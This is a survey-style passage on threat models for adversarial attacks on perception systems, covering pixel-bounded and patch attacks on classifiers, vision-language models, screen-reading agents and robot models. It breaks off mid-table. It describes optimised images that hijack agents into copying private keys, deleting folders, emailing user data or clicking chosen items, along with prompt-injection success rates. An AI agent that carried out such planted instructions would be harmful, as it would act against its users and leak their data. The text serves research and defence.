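# Whole-scene and patch-limited threat models for machine perception

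## What an attacker of a perception system is assumed to control

A perception system is a machine-learning model together with the sensors that feed it, such as a camera and a program that names what is in the picture, or a laser scanner and software that finds cars in its measurements. An adversarial input is one that an attacker has designed to make such a model err. The idea predates modern neural networks, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces it in its taxonomy of attacks to work from 1988 and to studies of spam filters in 2004. The field grew quickly after 2013, when two groups independently found a general way to compute how the model's error responds to each input value and then change the values slightly in the direction that increases the error. On photographs, the changes could be too small for a person to notice.

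No one can say whether a perception system withstands attack until the attack is specified. Someone with a printer can put a sticker in front of a camera, while someone with access to the camera's cable can replace the whole image. A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, treat it as part of the defence. Without one, they argue, a claim of robustness is often either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could flip bits in the model's memory. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that success rates obtained under different threat models are not comparable.

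### Goal, knowledge and permitted changes

An untargeted attacker succeeds if the system makes any mistake, while a targeted attacker needs a particular one. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, gives the example of an intruder trying to get past a face-recognition system into a secure building. The intruder has to be mistaken for someone with access, because being mistaken for a random stranger would not get them in.

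An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters, to black-box, where the attacker has neither and can at most send inputs and read the outputs. Limited knowledge hinders an attacker less than one might expect. According to NIST, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, and an attack built on one model often transfers to another that the attacker has not inspected. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask defenders to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, as cryptographers have done since the nineteenth century. They want defences tested with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence being tested.

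Research on perception systems has split over the remaining assumption, which is what changes the attacker may make. The scene is everything that one sensor or set of sensors records at a given moment. For a camera, the scene is an image x, a list of numbers giving the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel, scaled here from 0 to 1. A threat model specifies, for each x, the set of images that the attacker may put in its place. Three such sets matter most.

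The bounded whole-scene attacker may change every value in the scene, each by no more than a fixed small amount ε:

{ x′ : |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every value i }

Mathematicians call this set an ℓ∞ ball and ε its radius. Researchers often write ε as a fraction such as 8/255, because ordinary image files store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255.

The patch-limited attacker may set the values in one small region freely and can change nothing outside it. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, write the set as

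{ r⊙x + (1−r)⊙x′ : r ∈ R, x′ any image }

Here r is a stencil with 0 inside the patch and 1 everywhere else, R is the set of allowed stencils, one for each patch position, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The first term keeps the original picture outside the patch, and the second fills the patch with whatever the attacker chooses.

Complete takeover means control of every value with no limit on the size of the change. The permitted set is simply all images.

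A threat model can limit extent, which is how much of the scene an attacker can change, and magnitude, which is how much each value can change. The ℓ∞ ball limits only magnitude, while the patch set limits only extent. *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification* (2018) turns its patch attack into a whole-image attack by extending the mask to the full image and limiting the change in each value to at most 8/255.

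*Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) introduced the patch attacker, who uses a printed sticker and does not try to make it invisible. A standard classifier labeled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence, but "toaster" with 99% confidence when the sticker lay beside the banana. The paper also describes camouflaged patches, which must stay within ε of an innocent starting design. This constraint limits how the sticker looks but not how much it differs from the tabletop underneath, so a camouflaged patch is still a patch in the sense above and not a faint change to the scene.

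Other limits can apply under either threat model. An attacker who fires light at a laser scanner may be able to add only a limited number of false points. A printed object has to keep fooling the system as the angle and lighting change. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) gives two reasons for limiting the attacker: the input must stay valid (a pixel cannot be brighter than white), and the attacker may need to go unnoticed. Going unnoticed is the hardest of these limits to define, and it was sharply disputed.

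### Which limits do real attackers face?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, sorted attackers by what they may hand to the model. They distinguished five options, here from the tightest to the loosest:

- Indistinguishable perturbation: the attacker receives some input at random and may change it only in ways no human can detect.
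- Content-preserving perturbation: the attacker again starts from a given input, and may change it visibly as long as the content survives. Someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the video or add a border to get past a copyright filter, and the viewers will put up with it.
- Non-suspicious input: anything that a human would take for a real input. People banned from a site may wear any disguise that passes for an ordinary face, if guards are watching who do not know them.
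- Content-constrained input: anything that carries the payload. Spam has to deliver its advertisement and malware has to run.
- Unconstrained input: anything at all, as for a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that checks the owner's face.

Complete takeover is the unconstrained case. The ℓ∞ ball comes closest to the case where the altered image must be indistinguishable from the original, but it fits poorly. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is nearly invisible, yet for most images it is a large change by any of the usual measures. A patch is harder to classify because it is plainly visible but leaves the rest of the image unchanged, and people may not care about it. *Minority Reports Defense* (2020) points out that stickers on road signs are common, do not stop people from reading the sign, and do not lead to its immediate replacement.

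Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real product or service for which an attacker would need the altered input to be indistinguishable from the original. Yet well over fifty papers on defences had adopted nearly identical "standard rules", under which the attacker starts from a random image and can change it by no more than ε by some measure. The papers cited security as their motive but gave examples that did not fit these rules. An attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. An attacker who can try many inputs can submit unaltered ones until the model gets one wrong, and a defence that lowers ordinary accuracy makes this easier.

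Some later evidence suggests the same. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, whose researchers picked out 100 adversarial examples from 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked and blurred their images without optimising anything.

Defenders of the ℓ∞ ball concede much of this. Carlini and colleagues call such threat models highly limited but value them because they are precise enough to support careful work. Goodfellow, a co-author of both papers, calls the ball a toy game and compares it to the fruit fly in biology. He says its purpose is to let researchers know the right label for an attacked image without asking a person each time, not to make the attack invisible. If ε is small enough that the object cannot have changed, the old label still applies. That seems a good reason to study the ball, but accepting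 it means accepting the main criticism, that a score inside the ball measures how smoothly a model behaves near known examples and that any conclusion about security needs further argument.

### How the permitted set enters the attack and the training

The choice of set is not just a label on the final test. It sits inside the algorithms. The standard attack on the ℓ∞ ball is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the basis of both testing and defence. It repeats one step:

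xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

L is the loss, a number that is high when the model with parameters θ is wrong about the true label y. The gradient ∇ₓL shows whether raising each pixel value would raise the loss. The attack moves every value a small step α in the direction that raises the loss, and then the projection Π replaces the result with the nearest image in the permitted set. For the ℓ∞ ball, this means clipping each value to within ε of its original.

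The same loop works for a patch attack, but the projection restores everything outside the patch and keeps the values inside it between 0 and 1. Brown and colleagues optimised a single patch over many images, positions, rotations and sizes, so the attacker doesn't need to know the scene in advance.

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as

min over θ of E[ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

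where S is the set of permitted changes δ and E is the average over the training data. In practice the inner maximum means running projected gradient descent on each batch of images, and the outer minimum means training on the results with their correct labels. The model learns to resist S, whatever S is.

In 2017 adversarial training gave the best results yet for robust accuracy, the share of inputs a network still handles correctly under a stated attack. The trained network kept a robust accuracy of more than 89% on MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits. On the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, it kept 46% against white-box attack and 64% against attacks transferred from other models. Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack 100,000 times from random points around each of five example images per dataset and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This is decent evidence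 that the search gets close to the worst case, though they acknowledged that it is not proof. In 2025 NIST still listed adversarial training among the most promising defences, although it is known to reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs.

### How large is each set?

Neither the whole-scene attacker nor the patch attacker is stronger in every case. A 224×224 colour image, a common input size for classifiers, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. A whole-scene attacker might be allowed to change every value by at most 8/255, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. A patch attacker might be allowed to make any change within a 32×32 square, which covers 2% of the pixels and contains 3,072 values.

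The usual measures of a change are its ℓ0 size, the number of values changed; its ℓ∞ size, the largest single change; its ℓ1 size, the sum of the absolute changes; and its ℓ2 size, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, or straight-line distance. For the whole-scene attacker, the ℓ1 size can reach 150,528 × 8/255, or about 4,720, and the ℓ2 size can reach √150,528 × 8/255, or about 12.2. For the patch, each value can change by at most 1, so the ℓ1 size can reach 3,072 and the ℓ2 size can reach √3,072, or about 55.4.

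| Largest possible change | Whole scene, ε = 8/255 | 32×32 patch | Complete takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 (values changed) | 150,528 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| ℓ∞ (biggest single change) | 0.031 | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ1 (sum of changes) | 4,720 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| ℓ2 (straight-line distance) | 12.2 | 55.4 | 388 |

The whole-scene attacker can make a larger change than the patch attacker as measured by ℓ0 and ℓ1, but a much smaller one as measured by ℓ∞ and ℓ2. The ℓ1 ranking reverses at ε = 4/255, where the whole-scene attacker's ℓ1 size drops to about 2,360. The patch figures assume that the square covers pixels that are fully dark or fully bright. On a mid-grey background they halve, but the patch's ℓ2 size of 27.7 is still larger than the whole-scene attacker's 12.2. With 256 brightness levels, the whole-scene attacker can choose among roughly 10 to the power 185,000 distinct images, and the patch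 attacker among roughly 10 to the power 7,400, even with all 37,249 positions of the square included.

Goodfellow gives a smaller example of how much the choice of distance measure matters. Random noise of up to 0.3 on each pixel of a handwritten 4 leaves it clearly a 4, but moves it an ℓ2 distance of 4.8. The nearest 4 and 9 he could find in the dataset were only 2.83 apart. He argues for ℓ∞ because it stops an attacker from concentrating the whole perturbation on a few pixels to erase or add a stroke. A patch attack concentrates its perturbation in this way.

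### What follows from one set to another

Neither the ball nor the patch set contains the other. Brightening every pixel by 1/255 produces an image in the ball but not in the patch set, while pasting a white square on a dark road produces one in the patch set but far outside the ball. The two sets overlap only in faint changes confined to a small square. The set of images possible under complete takeover contains both.

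Containment determines when a result carries over from one threat model to another. Suppose every input in set A is also in set B. If some input in A fools the model, an attacker who has B can use it too, so a successful attack carries over to any larger set that contains A. If no input in B fools the model, none in A does either, so a guarantee carries over to any subset. Gilmer and colleagues state the rule for attacks as "a more powerful adversary can always mimic a weaker one" and use it to check published work. When a defence scores better against a stronger attacker than against a weaker one, the most likely explanation is that someone ran the stronger attack badly.

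Knowledge obeys the same logic. Robustness against white-box attackers implies robustness against black-box ones, and the reverse fails.

Robust accuracy is measured by running an attack, so it can only overstate how safe the model is. The failures it records also count against the model under any threat model that allows the same changes and more. Certified robust accuracy is the share of test inputs for which a proof shows that no attack within the threat model can change the correct answer. Xiang and colleagues certified 62.1% on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, against one square patch covering 2% of the pixels, placed anywhere. That figure also holds for every smaller square, but it guarantees nothing against faint noise over the whole picture, because the proof needs a mask that covers every altered pixel.

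Only an experiment can show whether a result for the ℓ∞ ball also holds for the patch set, or the reverse. Carlini and colleagues come close to denying this when they write that a model without robustness in an ℓp ball (the family that includes ℓ∞) will almost certainly lack it under more realistic threat models too. Their claim follows when the realistic attacker can do everything the bounded one can. But a person with a sticker cannot add noise to the whole scene, so for the patch attacker the claim is a reasonable conjecture.

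Early experiments also showed that a defence against small changes to the whole image can fail against large changes to part of it. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network to resist changes of up to ε = 0.3 per pixel, and it withstood many attacks within that limit. When Gilmer and colleagues let an attack change the background pixels without limit, leaving the digit alone, accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a single straight line at random across the image also fooled the network, after a median of six tries and with no knowledge of the model. Neither attack is strictly a patch, but both, like a patch, change fewer pixels by larger amounts. Under the standards that Carlini and colleagues propose, these attacks do not count as breaking the defence, because it never claimed to resist such changes, but they do show how little its claim covered.

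### When no defence is possible

Suppose the road ahead is blocked, and an attacker can make the camera produce exactly the image it would produce if the road were clear. Any program that works from this image alone receives the same input in both situations, so it must give the same answer in both and be wrong in one of them. Different training, more data or a larger network does not help, because the two inputs are identical.

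Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, state this formally for power grids, water networks and similar plants that linear equations describe. Let y(x, u, t) be the readings over time when the plant starts in state x under attack u. The attack is undetectable exactly when

y(x₁, u, t) = y(x₂, 0, t)

for some pair of starting states, which means that the attacked plant produces the readings of a healthy plant that began somewhere else. A monitor that follows the readings through time, and knows how the plant should move, is harder to fool than one that checks each moment separately, since the forgery has to obey the plant's equations at every instant. The condition keeps the same form. How many sensors an attacker must falsify to meet it depends on the plant.

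A program that answers at random can do better only by sharing out the errors. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) considers two inputs with different labels whose permitted sets overlap. An attacker can turn both into the same image, so if q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of answering correctly on each, then q₁ + q₂ ≤ 1. Together, all such constraints over a dataset form a linear program whose solution is the best score any classifier could reach against that attacker. Under complete takeover, all the permitted sets coincide, so the best policy is to ignore the image and always give the most common label. With 1,000 equally frequent classes, that policy is right one time in a thousand.

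The same test, applied to the weaker attackers, separates what is impossible from what is unsolved. Goodfellow's closest pair of differently labelled digits by the ℓ∞ measure, a 4 and a 9, differ by 0.76 at some pixel. Balls of radius 0.3 around them cannot touch, so a perfect score is logically possible there, and the 2017 network's errors came from the network, not the task. For a patch, the result depends on whether it can cover the object that matters. If it is too small, some evidence survives outside it. If it covers a distant pedestrian completely, the attacker can paint in empty road, and a patch is then as good as complete takeover for hiding that pedestrian. *Minority Reports Defense* presents work on patches partly as a stepping stone towards defending against attacks on the full image. But letting the patch grow with no cap on magnitude leads to complete takeover, not to the ℓ∞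 ball, and under complete takeover no guarantee is available from the image alone.

The argument holds only if the forgery matches exactly. A detector could use a slightly wrong shadow or a delay of a few milliseconds to identify the forgery. The argument also applies only to the readings that the attacker controls. A second sensor out of the attacker's reach adds information that the forged image cannot remove.

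## Vision-language models and agents that read screens

A vision-language model takes a picture and some text and writes a reply, so an attacker has more possible goals than with an image classifier, which can only pick a label from a list. The attacker might want the reply to contain a false web address or a command that another program will run. In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2024) attacked one of these models, LLaVA, with the same goals under four different limits. Such direct comparisons are rare. None of the six related attacks on vision-language models that they list used a patch.

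### One model under four limits

Bailey and colleagues consider four settings for the attacker. In the first, the attacker supplies the whole image without restriction. In the second, the attacker starts from an ordinary photograph and can change each pixel value by at most a fixed amount (an ℓ∞ bound). In the other two, the attacker freely chooses the pixels in a square patch, which either stays in the same place or appears at a random location each time. The patch settings are meant to represent websites, where an assistant looks at the user's screen and the attacker controls one picture on it.

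LLaVA joins an image encoder, which turns a picture into lists of numbers, to the language model Llama 2. The language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. An attacker with white-box access can therefore calculate how likely a desired reply is and follow the gradient towards it. The attack looks for

min over x′ ∈ S of Σ over c ∈ C of L( M(x′, c), B(c) )

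where S is the permitted set of images, C is a collection of user prompts, M(x′, c) is the model's output for image x′ and prompt c, and B(c) is the reply the attacker wants. L is small when the model gives that reply a high probability. The method is projected gradient descent again, except that the attacker now lowers the loss for a chosen reply instead of raising it for the correct one. From one limit to the next, the attacker changes S and the step size. For the moving patch, the attack also averages over random positions, because the attacker does not choose where the patch lands.

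The attacker sums over prompts because they have to finish the image before knowing what the user will ask, and an image tuned to one question may not work on another. Bailey and colleagues took their training prompts from a collection of 52,000 instructions and tested the finished images on 1,000 others.

For the first goal, the model had to answer every prompt with one fixed sentence telling the user to download a guide from the attacker's site. Any deviation counted as a failure. For the second, it had to write a command that would email the user's message to the attacker. The second goal is harder because the correct output changes with each prompt, so the model has to copy the user's message correctly as well as reproduce a template.

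| Limit | Share of pixels | Fixed sentence | Repeating the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ℓ∞, 32/255 | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| ℓ∞, 16/255 | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 100% | 99% | 73% |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 100% | 94% | 80% |
| ℓ∞, 2/255 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed patch, 100 pixels wide | 20% | 100% | 92% |
| Fixed patch, 80 pixels | 13% | 100% | 79% |
| Fixed patch, 60 pixels | 7% | 95% | 4% |
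| Fixed patch, 40 pixels | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Moving patch, 200 pixels | 80% | 99% | 36% |
| Moving patch, 160 pixels | 51% | 98% | 0% |
| Moving patch, 120 pixels | 29% | 0% | 0% |

Attack success drops sharply as the perturbation budget or patch size shrinks. A budget of 4/255 forces the fixed sentence 94% of the time, but 2/255 never does. A fixed patch works 95% of the time at 60 pixels and never at 40. A moving patch must cover just over half the image to reach 98%, and it never works at 120 pixels. These zeros mean that the search found no working attack, not that none exists. The search is also noisy, since on the harder goal it scored lower at 8/255 than at 4/255, even though every perturbation allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255.

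The 4/255 ball succeeded where the 40-pixel patch failed, even though the patch can move the image much farther in straight-line distance (up to 69, against 6.1). The total amount of change therefore does not explain these thresholds. For this model, the ball's advantage is that it can adjust 150,528 values, while the patch can adjust only 4,800.

Patches fall further behind on the harder goal. The 4/255 attack's success rate drops by 14 points, while the 60-pixel fixed patch's drops from 95% to 4% and the 160-pixel moving patch's from 98% to 0%. Bailey and colleagues also tried to make LLaVA answer as though the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome, even when asked which river runs beside it. They did not try patches on this third goal. An unconstrained image succeeded on 85% of 20 test questions, one within 32/255 on 40%, and one within 8/255 on 5%. The 4/255 threshold therefore applies to one fixed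 sentence and is not a general measure of LLaVA's weakness.

### What moving the patch did to the attack

The patches that had to work anywhere contained readable words from the target sentence, including "malware", "guide" and "download", along with a downward arrow and something like the Windows logo. The fixed patches and the unconstrained images contained nothing of the kind. Bailey and colleagues suggest that a fixed patch can exploit quirks in how the network processes one particular spot, whereas a moving patch has to use features that the network processes the same way wherever they are. The optimisation did not explicitly call for words, but it produced something close to a printed sign because random placement ruled out most of the alternatives.

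Moving patches were also more robust to two simple defences, random noise and JPEG compression. Bailey and colleagues think the readable features may be responsible, since people can still read them through noise. That is plausible, but the moving patches that worked also covered at least half the image at full strength, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of readability from that of size and strength. Among the ℓ∞ attacks, those with larger budgets survived better, which suggests that larger pixel changes help whether or not they form readable words.

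The attack images failed on models they were not optimised on. Images optimised on LLaVA never made BLIP-2, another open model, output the fixed target sentence, and images optimised on BLIP-2 never worked on LLaVA. A single image optimised on LLaVA and a third model together worked 99.8% of the time on LLaVA and 80.6% on the third model. It never worked on BLIP-2, though it made the target sentence somewhat more probable there.

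### The screenshot as a scene

An agent that operates a computer works in a loop. It takes a screenshot, a vision-language model decides what to do next, and a program turns the model's text into a click or a keystroke. Many agents first run a screen parser, which finds the buttons and text on the screen, draws numbered boxes around them and lists them in words. Most agents also shrink the screenshot to a size the model accepts. After the model replies, an action parser extracts the command and discards the rest. An attacker who controls only pixels must get an attack through all of these stages.

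The scene is the screenshot, and attackers differ in how much of it they control. A seller on a shopping site, or someone who posts a photograph, controls one image and usually cannot choose its position or what appears around it. The owner of a website, or an intruder who has broken into it, controls a whole page. Controlling the whole screen requires access to the user's machine, and an attacker with that access hardly needs an adversarial image. Wang, Bloch and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *EnvInjection* against attacks that alter screenshots directly, because agents capture screenshots locally, where a web attacker cannot reach them. If the magnitude of the changes is not capped, an attacker who controls the whole screen controls everything the agent sees and can display a counterfeit desktop.

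Attackers in this literature usually accept a second limit, keeping their image within ε of a benign one so that people who visit the page notice nothing. Their attacks therefore lie in the small overlap between the ℓ∞ ball and the patch set. If an attack succeeds under both limits, it is also available to an attacker who can change pixels freely in the same region, and to one who must stay within ε but can change the whole screen, provided they know as much about the agent. A failure under both limits doesn't show that either of these attackers would fail.

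### Malicious image patches

Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *MIP against Agent*, attacked agents built on the open model Llama 3.2 Vision in a Windows test environment. They put one patch, 1,000 pixels square, in the desktop wallpaper and another, 900 pixels square, in a social media post. The patches took up 14% and 12% of the screenshot, respectively. No pixel value could change by more than 25/255, and in the wallpaper they faded the change towards the corners of the patch. The attacker wanted the model to write a short program that would either overload the computer or open a pornographic website.

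The screen parser complicated the attack because gradients do not pass through it. Aichberger and colleagues ran the parser first, chose a region that none of its boxes touched, and optimised the picture with the boxes already drawn. If the altered pixels had changed what the parser found, the picture would have been optimised for the wrong input. They checked for such changes at intervals and found none.

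A patch optimised for one user request and one screenshot worked every time on that pair. With new requests, it still worked in 57% to 100% of cases when the model always chose its most likely token, depending on the setting and the target program. With a new screenshot, it never worked. Averaging the optimisation over 12 requests and 12 screenshots took at least 20,000 steps, compared with a few thousand at most for a single pair. The resulting patches worked every time on new requests and screenshots, and 75% to 90% of the time when the model sampled its tokens at random.

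Two harder tests lowered these figures. With another screen parser, which drew and described the boxes differently, success fell to between 40% and 98%. The two patches worked 67% and 42% of the time when the agent reached an unfamiliar version of the social media page only after several steps, with a record of those steps in its prompt. A patch optimised on three versions of Llama 3.2 worked at least 91% of the time on all three, but scored 0% on a fourth, as LLaVA's images had on BLIP-2.

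In all of these tests, Aichberger and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model's text matched the target program exactly. They reasoned that the agent would then run it.

### From text to a changed computer

In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents carry out an attacker's intended actions. They placed a 700-by-500-pixel patch at a fixed spot on a web page and let each pixel value change by up to 32/255. The attacker had 15 aims, including copying a private key, deleting a folder and stopping a service. Combining these aims with two web pages and four harmless user tasks gave 120 cases for each of five open models, and they optimised a separate patch for each model. They recorded whether the model produced the target text, whether the action parser accepted it as the intended action, and whether the computer's state changed.

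| Model in the agent | Target text | Accepted action | Computer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100% | 25.0% | 0% |
| All 600 cases | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

UI-TARS looks like the most vulnerable of the five agents if judged by the text it produced, but the safest if judged by its effects on the computer, because it clicked in the wrong places and strayed from the attacker's task. EvoCUA often kept inspecting the page instead of acting. In one successful attack, the agent opened a terminal, copied the file the attacker wanted and then went back to installing the program its user had asked for, so the user would have seen a finished task.

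The drop from 84.5% to 47.0% probably mixes two effects. Liu and colleagues describe the text measure as offline and the other two as online, and they attribute some of the losses to page rendering, cropping and compression. The final 20.3% may also overstate the attack's success, because all four harmless tasks already required the agent to open a terminal. The attack might succeed less often when a user only wants a web page summarised.

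However, attacks can achieve a high rate of executed actions. In *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) counted only clicks that the browser carried out, and their attack succeeded in 91.9% of cases across 2,250 tasks. The attacker controlled one product or profile picture and could change it by up to 16/255. Han and colleagues used the agent's code to identify the few tokens of the reply that survive the action parser, and optimised for those alone. When they targeted the whole reply instead, the success rate was 70.4%. The best of three earlier attacks succeeded in 17.4% of cases by the same measure.

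Their attacker also had an easier goal. The agent was already choosing among several suitable listings, and the attacker only had to influence that choice, whereas Liu and colleagues needed a terminal command unrelated to the user's request. This difference probably explains much of the gap between 92% and 20%.

### Did whole-image results predict what happened on screens?

The ℓ∞ experiments on LLaVA showed that faint changes to an image could control a model's output and that one image could work for many prompts. Both findings held up on screenshots. Only the patch experiments showed how much an attack could depend on position. When Liu and colleagues moved their patch to eight places around the spot it was optimised for, it produced the target text in none of 96 trials, compared with 11 of 12 at the original spot.

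An attacker can overcome this by averaging over positions, and the patch need not cover half the scene as it did for LLaVA. In *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, Seip and Hein (2026) let the attacker change one product image by at most 8/255, without knowing its place in a grid of five. They optimised the image to draw the model's attention rather than to produce particular output text. Attention here means the internal weights that determine how much each part of the screenshot contributes to the reply. Agents chose the attacker's product 83.7% of the time on average, against 20% for the unaltered image. However, choosing one product in five is a much looser target than an exact sentence, and the attacker knew the layout of the grid. Han and colleagues also averaged over neighbouring listings, and their success rate fell by only 2 to 8 percentage points on page arrangements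 not used in the optimisation.

The size results from LLaVA did not carry over to agents, and a patch's share of the scene is a poor guide to an attacker's power when scenes differ so much in resolution. On LLaVA, a patch covering 3% of the image failed even when its pixels could take any value. But LLaVA's entire input has 150,528 values, while the wallpaper patch of Aichberger and colleagues has three million before the agent shrinks the screenshot. Within one study, size still seems to matter. Han and colleagues had their lowest success, 69% to 80%, on home-service sites, where the thumbnails are often smaller, though requests there also depend less on the pictures. The magnitude of the perturbation also mattered, but without the sudden collapse seen on LLaVA. On shopping sites, a budget of 8/255 gave 73.2% success, doubling the budget gave 93.8%, and doubling it again gave 98.9%.

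Wang and colleagues studied an attacker who controls a whole page and may change each pixel value by up to 16/255. Their attack made five open models output a chosen click about 97% of the time. Even with control of the whole page, the attacker has to account for the monitor's colour profile, which alters pixel values between the page and the screenshot. The older approach, which optimises the change on a screenshot and adds it to the page unmodified, had a 0% success rate on every model. Wang and colleagues instead trained a small network to imitate the profile and optimised the change through it.

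This result casts some doubt on the earlier figures for malicious image patches, since Aichberger and colleagues inserted their patches into existing screenshots. Liu and colleagues' patches did pass through a live browser, and some worked. Their tests ran in virtual machines, which may not apply a comparable colour change, so the two findings need not conflict.

Resizing is usually an obstacle too, because it blends neighbouring pixels, and white-box attackers handle it by optimising through an approximation of the resizing step. Attackers can also exploit resizing. Zeeshan (2025), in *Chameleon*, hid instructions that become legible only when the system shrinks the picture, and reported 84.5% success against 32.1% for attacks that do not adapt to the model's responses. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) counts an attack as successful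 only if the model misses the hidden content at 512×512 pixels and recovers it at 64×64. That criterion restricts what a model can read at full size, so it fits neither the ball nor the patch set.

### Defences and what they cost the agent

The simple defences from the LLaVA experiments are less effective against a well-optimised product image. Han and colleagues found that 75.2% of their attacks still worked after JPEG compression and 82.5% after slight blurring. Random noise as strong as the attack itself cut the success rate to 45.7%, but the agent then completed only 58.5% of its ordinary tasks. Three defences built for other attacks on web agents, including one that looks for injected text, left the success rate at 86.5% or higher. This is unsurprising because the image contains no text and the resulting click looks like any other purchase.

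Han and colleagues also designed a defence against their own attack. It gives every item on the page a new random label at each step, so a fixed image can no longer steer the model towards a known label. The defence cut the attack's success rate on shopping tasks from 93.8% to 11.7%. However, the models could not use the random labels reliably, and their accuracy without any attack fell from 100% to 15.9%. Han and colleagues leave open whether training on random labels would restore that accuracy.

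### Commercial models in 2026

All the optimised patches on screens described so far targeted open models, because the attacker needs the model's gradients. Many companies build agents on open models, and patches still work after small changes to the model. Han and colleagues measured success rates of 81% to 94% on models closely related to the one they had optimised on, and 4.5% to 23.8% on other model families.

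Attacks that change what a model sees, without dictating its words, transfer more readily to other models. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives the example of an altered photograph of a pizza that GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described as a scene with elephants. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) describes attacks, also built on stand-in models, that redirected the meaning of images and exposed failures in image moderation. Bailey and colleagues drew this distinction in 2024, noting that the attacks known to transfer changed the perceived content of a picture, while theirs hid instructions in it. Their 0% transfer rate therefore applies to forced output, but an attack could still do harm by making a shopping agent mistake one product for another.

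Companies test their agents mostly for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6, working through a graphical interface without safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The Decoder reports no successful attacks on a browser agent using the later Claude Opus 5 in 129 scenarios. This is a large improvement, but the tests cover injection in general, such as hidden text on a web page, and don't show how the model would respond to optimised pixels.

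Resistance to text attacks may not extend to images. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) tested attacks sent over the chat service Discord to OpenClaw, an agent that loads defensive instructions at every launch. After 1,600 rounds of automated refinement, text alone never succeeded when the agent ran on GPT-5.5 and succeeded 32% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Adding an image to the text raised the success rates to 90% and 100%, respectively. This attacker could send the agent both a picture and written instructions, much more than a seller with one thumbnail on a crowded page can do.

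## Robots steered by vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model turns a camera image and a written instruction into movements of a robot. OpenVLA, the open model that most of the studies below attack, is a vision-language model whose reply encodes seven numbers: how far the gripper should move along three axes, how far it should turn about three, and whether it should open or close. The robot makes that small movement, the camera takes another picture, and the model runs again. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, write this loop as

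aₜ = f(xₜ, l) and sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ)

where xₜ is the image at step t, l the instruction, aₜ the action, and T the physics that carries the robot and its surroundings from one state s to the next. In LIBERO, the simulated benchmark behind most of the published numbers, an arm has 40 tabletop tasks in four groups of ten, with a limit of 220 to 520 steps depending on the group.

A single wrong movement of a robot arm is usually small, and the model can correct it using the next image, whereas a single wrong click by a web agent can do lasting harm. An attack on a robot therefore has to keep working while the arm moves, objects change places and, if there is a second camera on the wrist, that camera's whole view swings around. A whole-scene attacker can compute new noise for every frame, but a patch attacker usually has to choose one pattern beforehand and leave it in place.

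### Noise and patches against the same model

Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *ADVLA*, attacked OpenVLA through its vision encoder, whose output numbers are called features. Their attacker knows the encoder and the layer that passes its features on, but not the rest of the model. For each frame, the attack looks for noise within the ℓ∞ bound that maximises

1 − cos( F(x′), F(x) )

where F(x) is the list of features for the clean image and F(x′) the list for the altered one. The cosine is 1 when the two lists point the same way, so the attack scrambles what the robot sees without aiming at any particular movement. A sparse version of the attack changes only the image tokens that the encoder attends to most, about a tenth of them. (An image token here is a small square of the picture.) For comparison, Zhang and colleagues ran UADA, an earlier attack that optimises a visible patch to push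 the predicted action as far as possible from the correct one. These are the average failure rates over the four LIBERO groups, with 500 trials in each:

| Change to the camera image | Tasks failed |
|---|---|
| None | 23.5% |
| Random noise, 4/255 | 25.2% |
| Optimised noise, 2/255, two steps | 39.2% |
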